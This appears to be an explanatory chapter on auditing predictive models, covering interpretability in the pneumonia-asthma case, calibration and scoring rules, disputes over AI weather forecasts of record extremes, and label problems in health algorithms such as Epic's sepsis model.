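In the mid-1990s, researchers in a project funded by Cost-Effective HealthCare tried to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. The researchers measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing scores 0.5. On one dataset the networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, while on another the networks led by only about 0.02.

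The team also trained a system that produced readable rules. One of them, Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, was that a history of asthma lowers the chance of dying from pneumonia. The project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma tend to notice breathing trouble and seek help sooner. Hospitals usually admitted them directly to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

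The records therefore showed how often patients with asthma died when they received prompt, intensive treatment. A doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know how often such patients would die without it. Suppose 5% die in intensive care and 25% would die at home. A model trained on the records would forecast 5%, well below the 11% average in the data, and a hospital that relied on it would send home some of the patients who most needed a bed. Held-out data would not reveal the problem, because the patients in those data received the same intensive treatment and the 5% forecast would look perfectly calibrated.

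The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to remove it, such as dropping asthma from the inputs or retraining without the asthmatic patients. They still decided not to use the networks, because they had discovered the asthma problem only by reading a different, rule-based model. The networks might contain other dangerous patterns that were absent from the rules. For example, pregnant women might also receive aggressive treatment and therefore look safe to send home.

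The researchers chose logistic regression instead, despite its lower accuracy. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could see the negative weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

#### Looking again twenty years later

Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. They used a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, which has the form:

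log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

β₀ is a constant. Each fⱼ is a curve showing how much one input, such as age, raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of inputs. The model had 46 single terms and 10 pairs, few enough for a doctor to look at every one. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, an opaque model that combines many decision trees.

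The asthma pattern appeared again, and the model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana's 2017 account adds heart disease. The researchers suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. The original team had not noticed these other patterns, so it had reason to worry about what else the networks might contain.

The heart rate curve had a different problem. The recorded rate was zero for 91% of patients, which apparently meant that their heart rate was normal or that nobody had measured it. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, so no data supported the curve's shape in that range.

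An expert can repair this model by flattening or redrawing one curve. The expert has to choose the new shape, because the records contain little evidence about patients with asthma who went without prompt treatment. Caruana advises against deleting the asthma input. A model without it could probably still recover part of the pattern from other inputs, such as wheezing.

He also notes that the unedited model would suit an insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care. The same forecast can therefore be right for setting premiums but wrong for deciding which patients to admit.

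The case is good evidence that people can find a dangerous pattern more easily in a model they can read. It is weaker evidence about the neural networks, because nobody established what the networks had learned about asthma.

### Secrecy is a separate problem

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that people use "black box" both for models too complicated to understand and for models a company keeps secret. A model can be both. GraphCast is complicated, but its developers have publicly described its design and training. COMPAS, a tool American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, is secret, though its documentation suggests that people could understand it if they could see it.

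An auditor needs to know whether a model is secret or complicated, because publication would solve the problem with COMPAS but do little for GraphCast. Outsiders know the inputs to a complicated public model and can run experiments on it, but they may not even be able to submit a test case to a secret one. Rudin adds that companies have a reason to make secret models complicated, because competitors could easily reconstruct a simple one.

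During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality estimates from a proprietary model made by BreezoMeter. The model rated the air as good while people reported ash on their cars and several other models showed dangerous pollution. Outsiders could easily tell that the estimates were wrong, but they couldn't locate the error without access to the model or its data.

Complexity can also cause errors before a model does any calculation. COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information. If each one independently has a 1% chance of being entered wrongly, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

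### Should high-stakes forecasts require a readable model?

Rudin concludes that people should not use opaque models for high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. She calls a model interpretable if its form is restricted so that people in the field can follow it, such as a short list of rules or a sum of curves.

Rudin first argues that interpretability need not reduce accuracy, at least when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure. A list of three rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, predicted arrests in a Florida county about as accurately as COMPAS. In her own work on failures in New York's electricity grid, different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained more by reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and correcting them. The additive pneumonia model also supports her claim.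 The evidence is thinner for inputs like GraphCast's global weather grids. For images, she cites networks that compare parts of a picture with typical examples and are nearly as accurate as ordinary networks.

Rudin then argues that adding a second model to explain an opaque one does not solve the problem. If the explanation matched the original everywhere, people could use the explanation and discard the original. If it matches only 90% of the time, users don't know which explanations fall in the other 10%, and anyone looking for a fault has two models to examine. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximation can help doctors understand how a system behaves and can improve the combined accuracy of doctor and system. The two positions are compatible, because an explanation can be useful on average and still mislead an auditor about a particular error.

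Rudin gives a reason to expect that good interpretable models exist. She calls the set of models with nearly the best accuracy on a dataset the Rashomon set, and conjectures that if it contains many different models, at least one is probably simple enough to read. D'Amour and colleagues treat this abundance of models as a hazard because training may return a bad one, while Rudin treats it as an opportunity for an expert to choose among them. However, finding the simple model can be computationally very hard.

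Finally, Rudin holds that in high-stakes work the harm from a flawed model outweighs the extra effort of building a readable one. *The Secrets of Machine Learning (2019)* similarly says that the field developed around low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing advertisements. It goes further than Rudin's proposed rule by questioning whether any high-stakes decision needs an opaque model.

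#### The case for relying on proven accuracy

*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) takes the opposing view that demonstrated reliability can justify using a model that nobody can explain. Durán and Jongsma also defend this position. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieved pain. *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, also by London, argues that health professionals overestimate their ability to diagnose and predict, and undervalue statistical methods. If so, rejecting an accurate model leaves patients with worse diagnoses and predictions.

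Some writers have called the preference for interpretable medical systems a "lethal prejudice" for this reason. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) replies that clinicians may prefer a system they can understand to a more accurate one they cannot. It argues that this gives designers a reason to build the interpretable system, since patients don't benefit from an accurate model if their doctors ignore it.

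Rudin and London disagree less than they seem to, because Rudin's proposed rule applies only when an interpretable model performs equally well, and London's argument matters most when the opaque model performs better. The pneumonia researchers faced this harder choice on the dataset where the network scored 0.86 and the regression 0.77, and they gave up the extra accuracy to avoid errors they could not see.

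#### What counts as demonstrated reliability?

The pneumonia networks were accurate on held-out patients, but that accuracy didn't measure what would happen if doctors acted on the forecasts. To show that a network was reliable for admissions, the researchers would have needed a trial in which it influenced which patients were sent home. They had planned a clinical trial but rejected the networks, partly because they thought using one in the trial might harm patients. Reading a model can reveal some dangers before a trial exposes patients to them.

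The retina experiment is another problem for the reliability argument. Ten networks did almost equally well on familiar cameras but behaved differently from one another on a new one, so a good record on the old cameras would not have justified using any of them with the new camera. A good record for one network also does not carry over to a retrained copy.

An interpretable form does not guarantee reliability either. The epidemic model had only two parameters, yet its forecasts varied enormously. The pneumonia regression contained the same asthma error as the rules. Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model, also a penalized logistic regression, performed poorly when outside researchers tested it in a hospital. A hospital therefore needs evidence from actual use whichever kind of model it chooses. If that evidence is bad and the model is interpretable, hospital staff can start looking for the error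 in the weights, provided the supplier lets them see those.

How much a doctor or forecaster can correct the model also matters. Blackman's review of the published arguments finds a compelling case against opaque medical systems that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation. A doctor who knows that asthma is dangerous can overrule a forecast of low risk, whereas an automatic admissions system would send the patient home.

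The reliability argument is stronger in weather forecasting than in hospitals. New observations arrive every day, and a forecast of rain does not change whether it rains. A weather service can therefore run an opaque model beside its existing one for months and compare the results before anyone relies on it. A hospital can't compare models as cleanly once its alarms affect treatment. Even in weather forecasting, months of ordinary days provide little evidence of how a model will perform in record heat, when an error may lead to the most deaths.

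## Measuring whether the forecasts are wrong, and in what way

A record of a model's forecasts and their outcomes is enough to measure how wrong the model is, even if its inner workings are unknown. But a single score computed from that record can hide the kind of error the model makes. Suppose a river agency has such a record for 1,000 days. Its model gave a flood probability of 0.1 on 900 days, and floods followed on 45 of them. It gave 0.6 on the other 100 days, and floods followed on 30.

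### Calibration, discrimination and alarms

The model is poorly calibrated. The river flooded on 5% of the days with a forecast of 0.1 and on 30% of the days with a forecast of 0.6, so both forecasts were double the actual rate. Good calibration alone would not be enough, because the river flooded on 7.5% of all days, and an agency that forecast 0.075 every morning would be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone decide when to evacuate.

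A constant forecast like that has no discrimination, meaning that it does not separate days with floods from days without. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the same measure as the AUC of the pneumonia models. Here it is the chance that a random flood day had a higher forecast than a random day without a flood, with ties counting half. In the river record, 40% of flood days had the higher of the two forecast values and 92.4% of the other days had the lower one, so the flood day had the higher forecast in 37% of such pairs. Another 58% are ties, which add 29%, so the AUROC is 0.66.

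Halving every forecast would correct the calibration but leave the AUROC at 0.66, because the AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts. A hospital that knows only a model's AUROC therefore can't tell whether patients with a forecast of 18% develop sepsis 18% of the time.

If the agency raises an alarm whenever the forecast exceeds 0.5, it raises 100 alarms, and floods follow 30 of them. The positive predictive value, the share of alarms followed by the event, is 30%. The agency also misses 45 of the 75 floods, a miss rate of 60%.

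Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the event is. Suppose another river floods on 1% of days, and the model still catches 40% of its floods and raises false alarms on 7.6% of the other days. The AUROC is unchanged, but only 5% of the alarms are now correct.

### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. For the river it is:

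(45 × 0.9² + 855 × 0.1² + 30 × 0.4² + 70 × 0.6²) / 1,000 = 0.0750

Stating the base rate of 0.075 every day would score 0.075 × 0.925 = 0.0694. The model does worse than that, and an agency that looked no further might scrap it. But the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

- Uncertainty is the score of the constant base-rate forecast, 0.0694. It depends on the river and not on the model.
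- Discrimination measures how far the flood frequency in each group of days lies from the base rate: 0.9 × (0.05 − 0.075)² + 0.1 × (0.30 − 0.075)² = 0.0056.
- Miscalibration measures how far the forecasts lie from those frequencies: 0.9 × (0.1 − 0.05)² + 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.30)² = 0.0113.

Apart from rounding, 0.0694 − 0.0056 + 0.0113 = 0.0750. If the agency replaced forecasts of 0.1 with 0.05 and forecasts of 0.6 with 0.30, the miscalibration would disappear and the score would fall to about 0.0638. That is 8% better than always forecasting the base rate, so the model is worth keeping.

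Most of the avoidable error is in the size of the probabilities rather than their order, and four-fifths of the miscalibration comes from the 100 high forecasts. The agency can correct this miscalibration without changing the model. To get the score below 0.0638, it would need forecasts that better separate flood days from other days. The score doesn't show whether the inputs lack the necessary information or the model fails to use it.

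It also does not show why the forecast probabilities were double the recorded flood rates. The developers may have trained the model on wetter years, or a new flood wall may have halved the number of floods. The flood log may also be missing half the floods. In that case the true counts are 90 and 60, the original forecasts were perfectly calibrated, and the agency would make them too low by halving them.

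Real models produce many different probabilities, with too few cases at each to compute a frequency. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, address this with isotonic regression, which replaces forecasts with observed averages but never gives a higher forecast a lower average. If floods followed 25% of the forecasts of 0.2 and 15% of an equal number of forecasts of 0.3, the method would assign 20% to both. The corrected score is somewhat optimistic, as is the river's 0.0638, because the corrections are fitted to the same cases that are then scored.

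### Scoring a forecast of a value

The Brier score is proper, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If the true probability is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)², which is lowest, and therefore best, only when f equals p.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends this to temperatures and other quantities. It takes the Brier score for the event "the temperature is z or lower" and adds it up over every possible z:

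CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the value is z or lower, y is the observed value, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y is no greater than z and 0 otherwise. The result is in degrees, and it equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single value.

For the earlier example of a day that is equally likely to reach 30°C or 40°C, a single forecast of 35°C has a CRPS of 5 whichever temperature occurs. An ensemble with half its members at each temperature has F(z) = 0.5 everywhere between them, so its CRPS is 0.5² × 10 = 2.5. The ensemble scores better because it includes both possible outcomes.

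### The forecaster's dilemma

People tend to check forecasts only after something extreme has happened. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, give the example of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. An Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, though the scientists later won their appeal. Forecasts matter most when extreme events happen, but checking them only then gives the best scores to whoever always predicts disaster. An agency that forecast a flood with certainty every day would have a perfect Brier score of 0 on the river's 75 flood days, but a score of 0.925 over all 1,000 days.

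Less obvious exaggeration pays too. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 values of a quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One-third of its variance was predictable. A perfect forecaster stated the predictable part, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to it every time. These were their average squared errors:

| Forecast | All cases | Largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
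| Always 0 | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

Extreme outcomes in this simulation are largely luck. When the outcome is 2, the predictable part averages 0.67, so the perfect forecast is on average 1.33 too low, while the extremist's is 1.17 too high. The effect weakens as the quantity becomes more predictable. Lerch and colleagues found that when luck mattered little enough, the perfect forecast scored better than the extremist's even on extreme outcomes.

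One remedy is to select cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, for example by checking every day on which the model forecast a record. Another is the threshold-weighted CRPS, which keeps every case but counts only the part of the integral above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 38°C, the ensemble split between 30°C and 40°C scores 0.5² × 2 = 0.5 whichever temperature occurs. A service that always forecasts 40°C scores 0 on the hot days and 2 on the others, averaging 1, so exaggerating no longer gives it the better score. In the simulation, when the CRPS was weighted this way towards the top 5%, the perfect forecast scored 0.018 and the extremist 0.575.

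### Do learned weather models fail on records?

A dispute about forecasts of record-breaking weather centres on the choice of score. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared the physics model HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. All four models are deterministic, meaning they give one value for each place and time. Zhang and colleagues defined records much as Wessel and colleagues did, but without matching the hour of the day. For 2020, ERA5 contained 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land outside Antarctica.

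Across all days, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast is made). For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time. The results for 2018 were similar. The learned models also forecast too few records, and the wider the margin by which a record was broken, the further their forecasts fell short. Zhang and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that the models' forecasts are implicitly capped near the most extreme value in the training data. Co-author Sebastian Engelke concluded in a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) that for the most extreme events "physics-based models remain indispensable".

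They knew about the forecaster's dilemma and ran two checks that avoid it. First, they selected cases in which both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast had forecast a record. HRES still had the smaller error, though on far fewer cases. Second, they plotted positive predictive value against the share of records caught at many alarm thresholds, and HRES did better than each learned model. These checks are stronger evidence than the errors on record days.

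The growing shortfall is weaker evidence of a cap than it looks, because a perfect forecast with no cap can also have a shortfall that grows in a straight line. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the perfect forecast is too low by an average of 1.33 when the outcome is 2 and by 2.00 when the outcome is 3. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to the study by Zhang and colleagues.

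#### The same question put to ensembles

Wessel and colleagues compared only ensemble forecasts. They tested ECMWF's 50-member physics ensemble against two learned ensembles, WeatherGen (56 members) and WeatherNext 2 (64 members), on land temperatures in 2022 up to five days ahead. They also tested a version of the physics ensemble corrected with a regression, which was fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019 and shifted the ensemble's average and adjusted its spread at each location.

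| Ensemble | Heat records above every member | Improvement in Brier score for records | Records observed per record expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, uncorrected | 39–45% | (baseline) | 1.48 |
| Physics, corrected | 9–16% | 14% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% | 0.97 |

The ranges cover the different lead times, and the other figures are for three days ahead. The last column is the number of records divided by the number implied by the forecast probabilities, so a value above 1 means the ensemble predicted too few records.

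The study's most striking number, the share of records above every ensemble member, covers only days when a record occurred, so it is open to the forecaster's dilemma. The corrected physics ensemble, for example, does as well as the learned ensembles on this measure partly because it forecasts records too often. The larger learned ensembles also have slightly more chances to include an extreme member. The Brier scores are better evidence because they also count false alarms, and both learned ensembles lead on those scores too.

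The correction, a regression with no model of the atmosphere, gave the physics ensemble more than half of WeatherNext 2's improvement in the Brier score. Much of the physics ensemble's disadvantage on heat records therefore came from correctable errors in its average and spread.

The study covers one variable in one year. Temperature varies smoothly over space and time, so good forecasts of record heat don't show that the models can forecast record rainfall or tropical cyclones. ECMWF has also increased the resolution of its ensemble since 2022.

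#### One set of forecasts, several rankings

Biegert and colleagues, including Zhang, tested whether the choice of metric could explain the conflicting findings. They applied several metrics to the same cases, using deterministic forecasts for 2022 from HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's learned model Aurora.

When they measured squared error only where a record had occurred, HRES generally won for heat, cold and wind, as Zhang and colleagues had found. Next they used a threshold-weighted squared error, which also counts false alarms. HRES now did considerably worse than all three learned models at longer lead times, and Aurora was generally best. The counts explain the reversal. For every 100 heat records that occurred, the models produced:

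| Model | Records caught | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

Measuring error only on record days ignores the last column, where HRES does worst. The threshold-weighted squared error has a bias in the other direction. The penalty is 3 if a model forecasts 1°C above the record and the temperature ends up 1°C below it, but only 1 if the model forecasts 1°C below the record and the temperature ends up 1°C above it. Few people who issue heat warnings would want a false alarm to count three times as much as a miss. The metric may also favour learned models, because many of them minimise a similar squared error in training.

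With these counts, a user should prefer HRES to Aurora if one miss is worse than about 3.3 false alarms. But this assumes that the user raises an alarm only when the forecast itself exceeds the record. A user who knows that Aurora's forecasts of extremes are too mild can set a lower alarm threshold for it.

Biegert and colleagues split the threshold-weighted error into the same three parts as the river's Brier score to find out how much such adjustments could achieve. Discrimination was similar for all the models, though Pangu-Weather was consistently the weakest, and most of the difference between models was due to miscalibration. An earlier paper led by Biegert, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), converted single forecasts from HRES and three learned models into probabilities by a common method before scoring them. It found that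 the learned models' forecasts generally contained more information about extremes than those from HRES. Together, these results suggest that the learned models' forecasts often contain the information needed to predict a record, but give temperatures that are too mild.

That conclusion depends on the definition of calibration. The split counts a forecast as calibrated if it equals the average outcome on similar days, but HRES is not designed to forecast an average. Biegert and colleagues also used only one year of data and one physics model, and they calculated confidence intervals as if errors at neighbouring places and times were independent, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

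#### Why did HRES come closer on record days?

Wessel and colleagues attribute HRES's success on record days to its forecasting one physically possible outcome, whereas models trained on squared error forecast a milder average. This explains why HRES forecasts more records, but not why its forecasts were closer to the observed temperatures and wind speeds.

Suppose the simulation by Lerch and colleagues had a third forecaster, who states one outcome drawn at random from the correct distribution. When the real outcome is 2, these draws average 0.67, the same as the perfect forecast, because both depend on the same predictable part. The draws' scatter adds 0.67 to the squared error, which on the largest 5% of outcomes is 2.79, compared with 2.12 for the perfect forecast. On record days, a forecast of a single realistic outcome should therefore do worse than a forecast of the average. HRES did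 better, so it must have exaggerated, had an easier test or forecast the records with more skill.

There is evidence that HRES exaggerates heat, since it forecast 152 heat records for every 100 that occurred. It forecast about the right number of cold and wind records.

There is also evidence that the test was easier for HRES. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed common practice by checking the learned models against ERA5 and checking HRES against its own initial conditions. But they selected the records from ERA5, and on those occasions HRES's initial conditions seemed slightly less extreme for heat and cold, which would have given HRES a milder target. They also checked all the models against HRES's initial conditions, using the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, and HRES again performed better.

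Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the test for 2020 on a coarser grid and varied only the dataset used as the truth. For heat and cold records two days ahead, all three learned models had smaller errors than HRES when scored against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest error when scored against its own initial conditions. For observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors than the learned models with either dataset and at every lead time tested. Wind is therefore the best remaining evidence for Zhang and colleagues' conclusion, although the learned models did better than HRES against ERA5 in cases where both they and HRES had forecast a wind record.

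#### Two datasets, two sets of records

The choice of reference data also affects which days count as records. In 2022, Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 cases of record heat in ERA5 and 795,818 in HRES's initial conditions, using the same thresholds for both, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Part of the disagreement comes from mountains, which HRES represents in more detail because its grid spacing is about 9 km, compared with 31 km for ERA5.

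The main results use HRES's initial conditions as the truth. Against ERA5, the physics ensemble had a better Brier score for records than either learned ensemble at three days ahead, but not at three and a half. By contrast, in a separate test on 2020, an older learned ensemble trained only on ERA5 clearly beat the physics ensemble when ERA5 was the truth and did worst when HRES's initial conditions were. A model can evidently score worse for reproducing its training dataset when it is evaluated against a different one.

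Weather stations provide a partly independent check. Neither learned ensemble was trained directly on their measurements, although both reference datasets draw on them. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2 improved on the physics ensemble's Brier score for records by 10% at three days ahead and 19% at three and a half days, and WeatherGen improved on it by 7% and 16%. But half of the station records were above every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics ensemble. The learned ensembles therefore missed fewer records than the physics ensemble, but far more than the gridded results had suggested.

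Van Velthoven and colleagues extended the comparison to four learned ensembles and to cold and wind, again for 2022. When forecasts two days ahead were scored against ERA5, all four had a better threshold-weighted CRPS than the physics ensemble for heat records (by 18–34%) and cold records (by 34–41%). Three were also better for wind, while the fourth, a small version of an older model, was 29% worse. When the forecasts were scored against HRES's initial conditions instead, three of the four generally lost their advantage at the threshold for a heat record.

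They also found that about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat records came from days without a record, when it assigned a record a lower probability than the physics ensemble did. Avoiding false alarms is part of forecasting rare events well, but this kind of improvement is little evidence that a model will anticipate the next record heatwave.

Together, the studies give good evidence that learned ensembles can match or beat the physics ensemble on record heat. They don't show how well any of these models extrapolates, because a record for London may resemble weather from Madrid in a global model's training data. Experiments that withhold similar events from training test extrapolation more directly.

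### How many events are enough?

Suppose a model gives a warning before every one of 300 floods. Its true miss rate could still be about 1%, because a model that misses 1% of floods has a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of catching 300 in a row. With no misses in n independent events, the upper limit on the miss rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 floods without a miss. A single miss among the 300 would raise the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

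The agency's river floods on 7.5% of days, so 300 floods would take about 11 years to collect. By then the agency may well have replaced the model. It could instead pool data from many rivers, but a low overall miss rate might then hide a high one on a particular river.

Scores that give extra weight to extreme events do not make up for a shortage of such events. In most of their simulations, Lerch and colleagues found that tests using these tail-weighted scores were no better than tests using ordinary scores at identifying the more accurate forecast from the same number of cases.

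Weather studies have fewer independent events than cases, because many cases are the same heatwave counted at neighbouring places and successive times. Van Velthoven and colleagues had 5,129 cases of record heat in ERA5, but only 28 exceeded the old record by more than two standard deviations of that month's yearly maxima. If a model had forecast all 28 and they were independent, its true miss rate could still be as high as 10%. If the 28 came from just five separate heatwaves, it could be as high as about 45%.

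## Checking the outcome data, the site and the kinds of case

Every score in the previous section compares forecasts with recorded outcomes, so a mistake in the record looks like a mistake in the model, and engineers could spend months trying to fix a model that has nothing wrong with it. Suppose 300 of a hospital's 10,000 patients develop sepsis, but its records miss 60 of them and wrongly list 97 other patients as septic. A perfect model would raise an alarm only for the 300 real cases. Judged by the records, it would catch only 240 of 337 cases, or 71%, and 60 of its 300 alarms would count as false.

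An auditor therefore checks the data before the model, starting with the outcome label because every later figure depends on it. Next, the auditor settles what counts as one forecast (a patient's whole stay or a single score) and compares sites, since results that count different things can't show which hospital has the problem. The auditor then breaks the results down by kind of case. If doctors test elderly patients for infection more often than young ones, miss rates by age will partly reflect that difference in testing. The auditor checks training coverage last because testing it properly may require retraining the model. The other checks need only the forecasts and the patients' records, so a hospital can run them even on a secret model.

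### When the label measures something else

American health systems use commercial software to choose patients with complex needs for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients who received the same score from one widely used product. The software forecast medical costs rather than illness. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally sick White patients.

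Suppose two patients have the same illnesses, but one sees doctors often and costs $12,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $8,000. A model that forecasts both costs exactly will still rank the second patient lower, and a programme for people expected to cost over $10,000 will leave that patient out. Comparing the forecasts with actual costs can't reveal the problem, because the cost forecasts are correct. The researchers found it by using a second measure, signs of uncontrolled illness, to compare patients who had the same score.

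Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. This estimate doesn't measure the effect of any particular new label. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* recounts that they also showed that forecasting a more direct measure of medical need, instead of spending, improved both accuracy and equity. Since changing the label reduced the error, at least part of the error came from the label.

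Odd predictors can be a sign of this kind of fault. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, whose first stage covers the choice of target, describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These have little to do with strokes, but they identify people who use a lot of health care. Such people may also be more likely to have a stroke diagnosed. If so, the model is partly forecasting who sees a doctor.

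The disaster database EM-DAT also lists only reported disasters, so a heatwave that nobody reports is missing from it. *TailWeather* (2026), a dataset for training and testing learned weather models on extremes, bases its labels on the physical weather and uses disaster records only as an independent check.

### One model, three definitions of sepsis

Even when the agreed target is sepsis, hospitals can define it in several ways. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals, without showing staff the scores. They compared the scores for 198,494 hospital visits with each of three definitions. Sepsis-3 is the usual definition in research, and version 2 was trained on it. American hospitals use SEP-1 for quality reporting. The Adult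 Sepsis Event (ASE) definition is for public health surveillance and requires sustained antibiotic treatment.

| Definition | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Average precision | Average precision divided by incidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 0.16 | 13 |
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 0.24 | 8 |
| ASE | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 0.11 | 6 |

Precision is another name for positive predictive value, and average precision summarises it across all thresholds. Dutta and colleagues say performance was highest for Sepsis-3, which is true of precision but not of AUROC. A model that ranked patients at random would have an average precision equal to the incidence, so the last column divides average precision by incidence. The resulting order matches that of the AUROC. One possible reason SEP-1 scores higher is that it relies on signs such as fever and a fast heart rate, which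 the model also receives as inputs.

The model was identical in all three rows, so the gap between 0.85 and 0.94 comes entirely from the label, including how each definition sets the time of onset. If one hospital reports 0.85 and another 0.94, an auditor can't conclude anything about their models before checking the definitions. Checking only the name of the definition may not be enough. The four-system study by Wong and colleagues and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), a study at Tufts Medicine in Boston by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, both used Sepsis-3, but the first measured organ dysfunction with the full SOFA score, which includes laboratory tests, and the second used a quick bedside version.

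To find out which definition is right, doctors have to read patients' records and decide who really had sepsis, because these comparisons don't show it. Dutta and colleagues reviewed 35 randomly chosen records to confirm that their software applied the definitions correctly. Even if they found no mistakes, the true error rate could be as high as 8%. At the hospital in the opening example, mislabeling only 1% of the patients without sepsis made 29% of the recorded cases false. A more informative review would sample recorded cases and other patients separately to include enough of both.

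### Why version 1 did badly

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested version 1 of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalisations. The AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. At an alarm threshold of 6, the model detected 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its alarms were correct.

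Researchers have suggested three causes, and there is some evidence for each.

The label is one possible explanation. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the study's researchers said that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise. Version 1 of the model had an AUROC of 0.83 in a study at another hospital that also used diagnosis codes. This result fits the explanation, but the two studies differed in their patients as well as their labels.

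Another possible source of error is the use of antibiotics as a predictor, which would raise the score only once a doctor already suspected an infection. Dutta and colleagues cite a test of this by Kamran and colleagues, who found that version 1's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when they used only scores from before treatment. In that study, the model was no better than guessing when a warning would have been most useful.

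Version 2 did better on the same kind of test. When Wong and colleagues moved the event earlier, to the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, the model's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found little or no loss when they stopped the evaluation at cultures and antibiotics, but stopping at the first lactate order reduced the AUROC for Sepsis-3 from 0.89 to 0.75. Doctors order lactate tests for patients they suspect of having sepsis, so some of version 2's apparent accuracy may still reflect their suspicions. But average precision rose to 0.38 in the same lactate analysis, which suggests the mix of patients had changed too.

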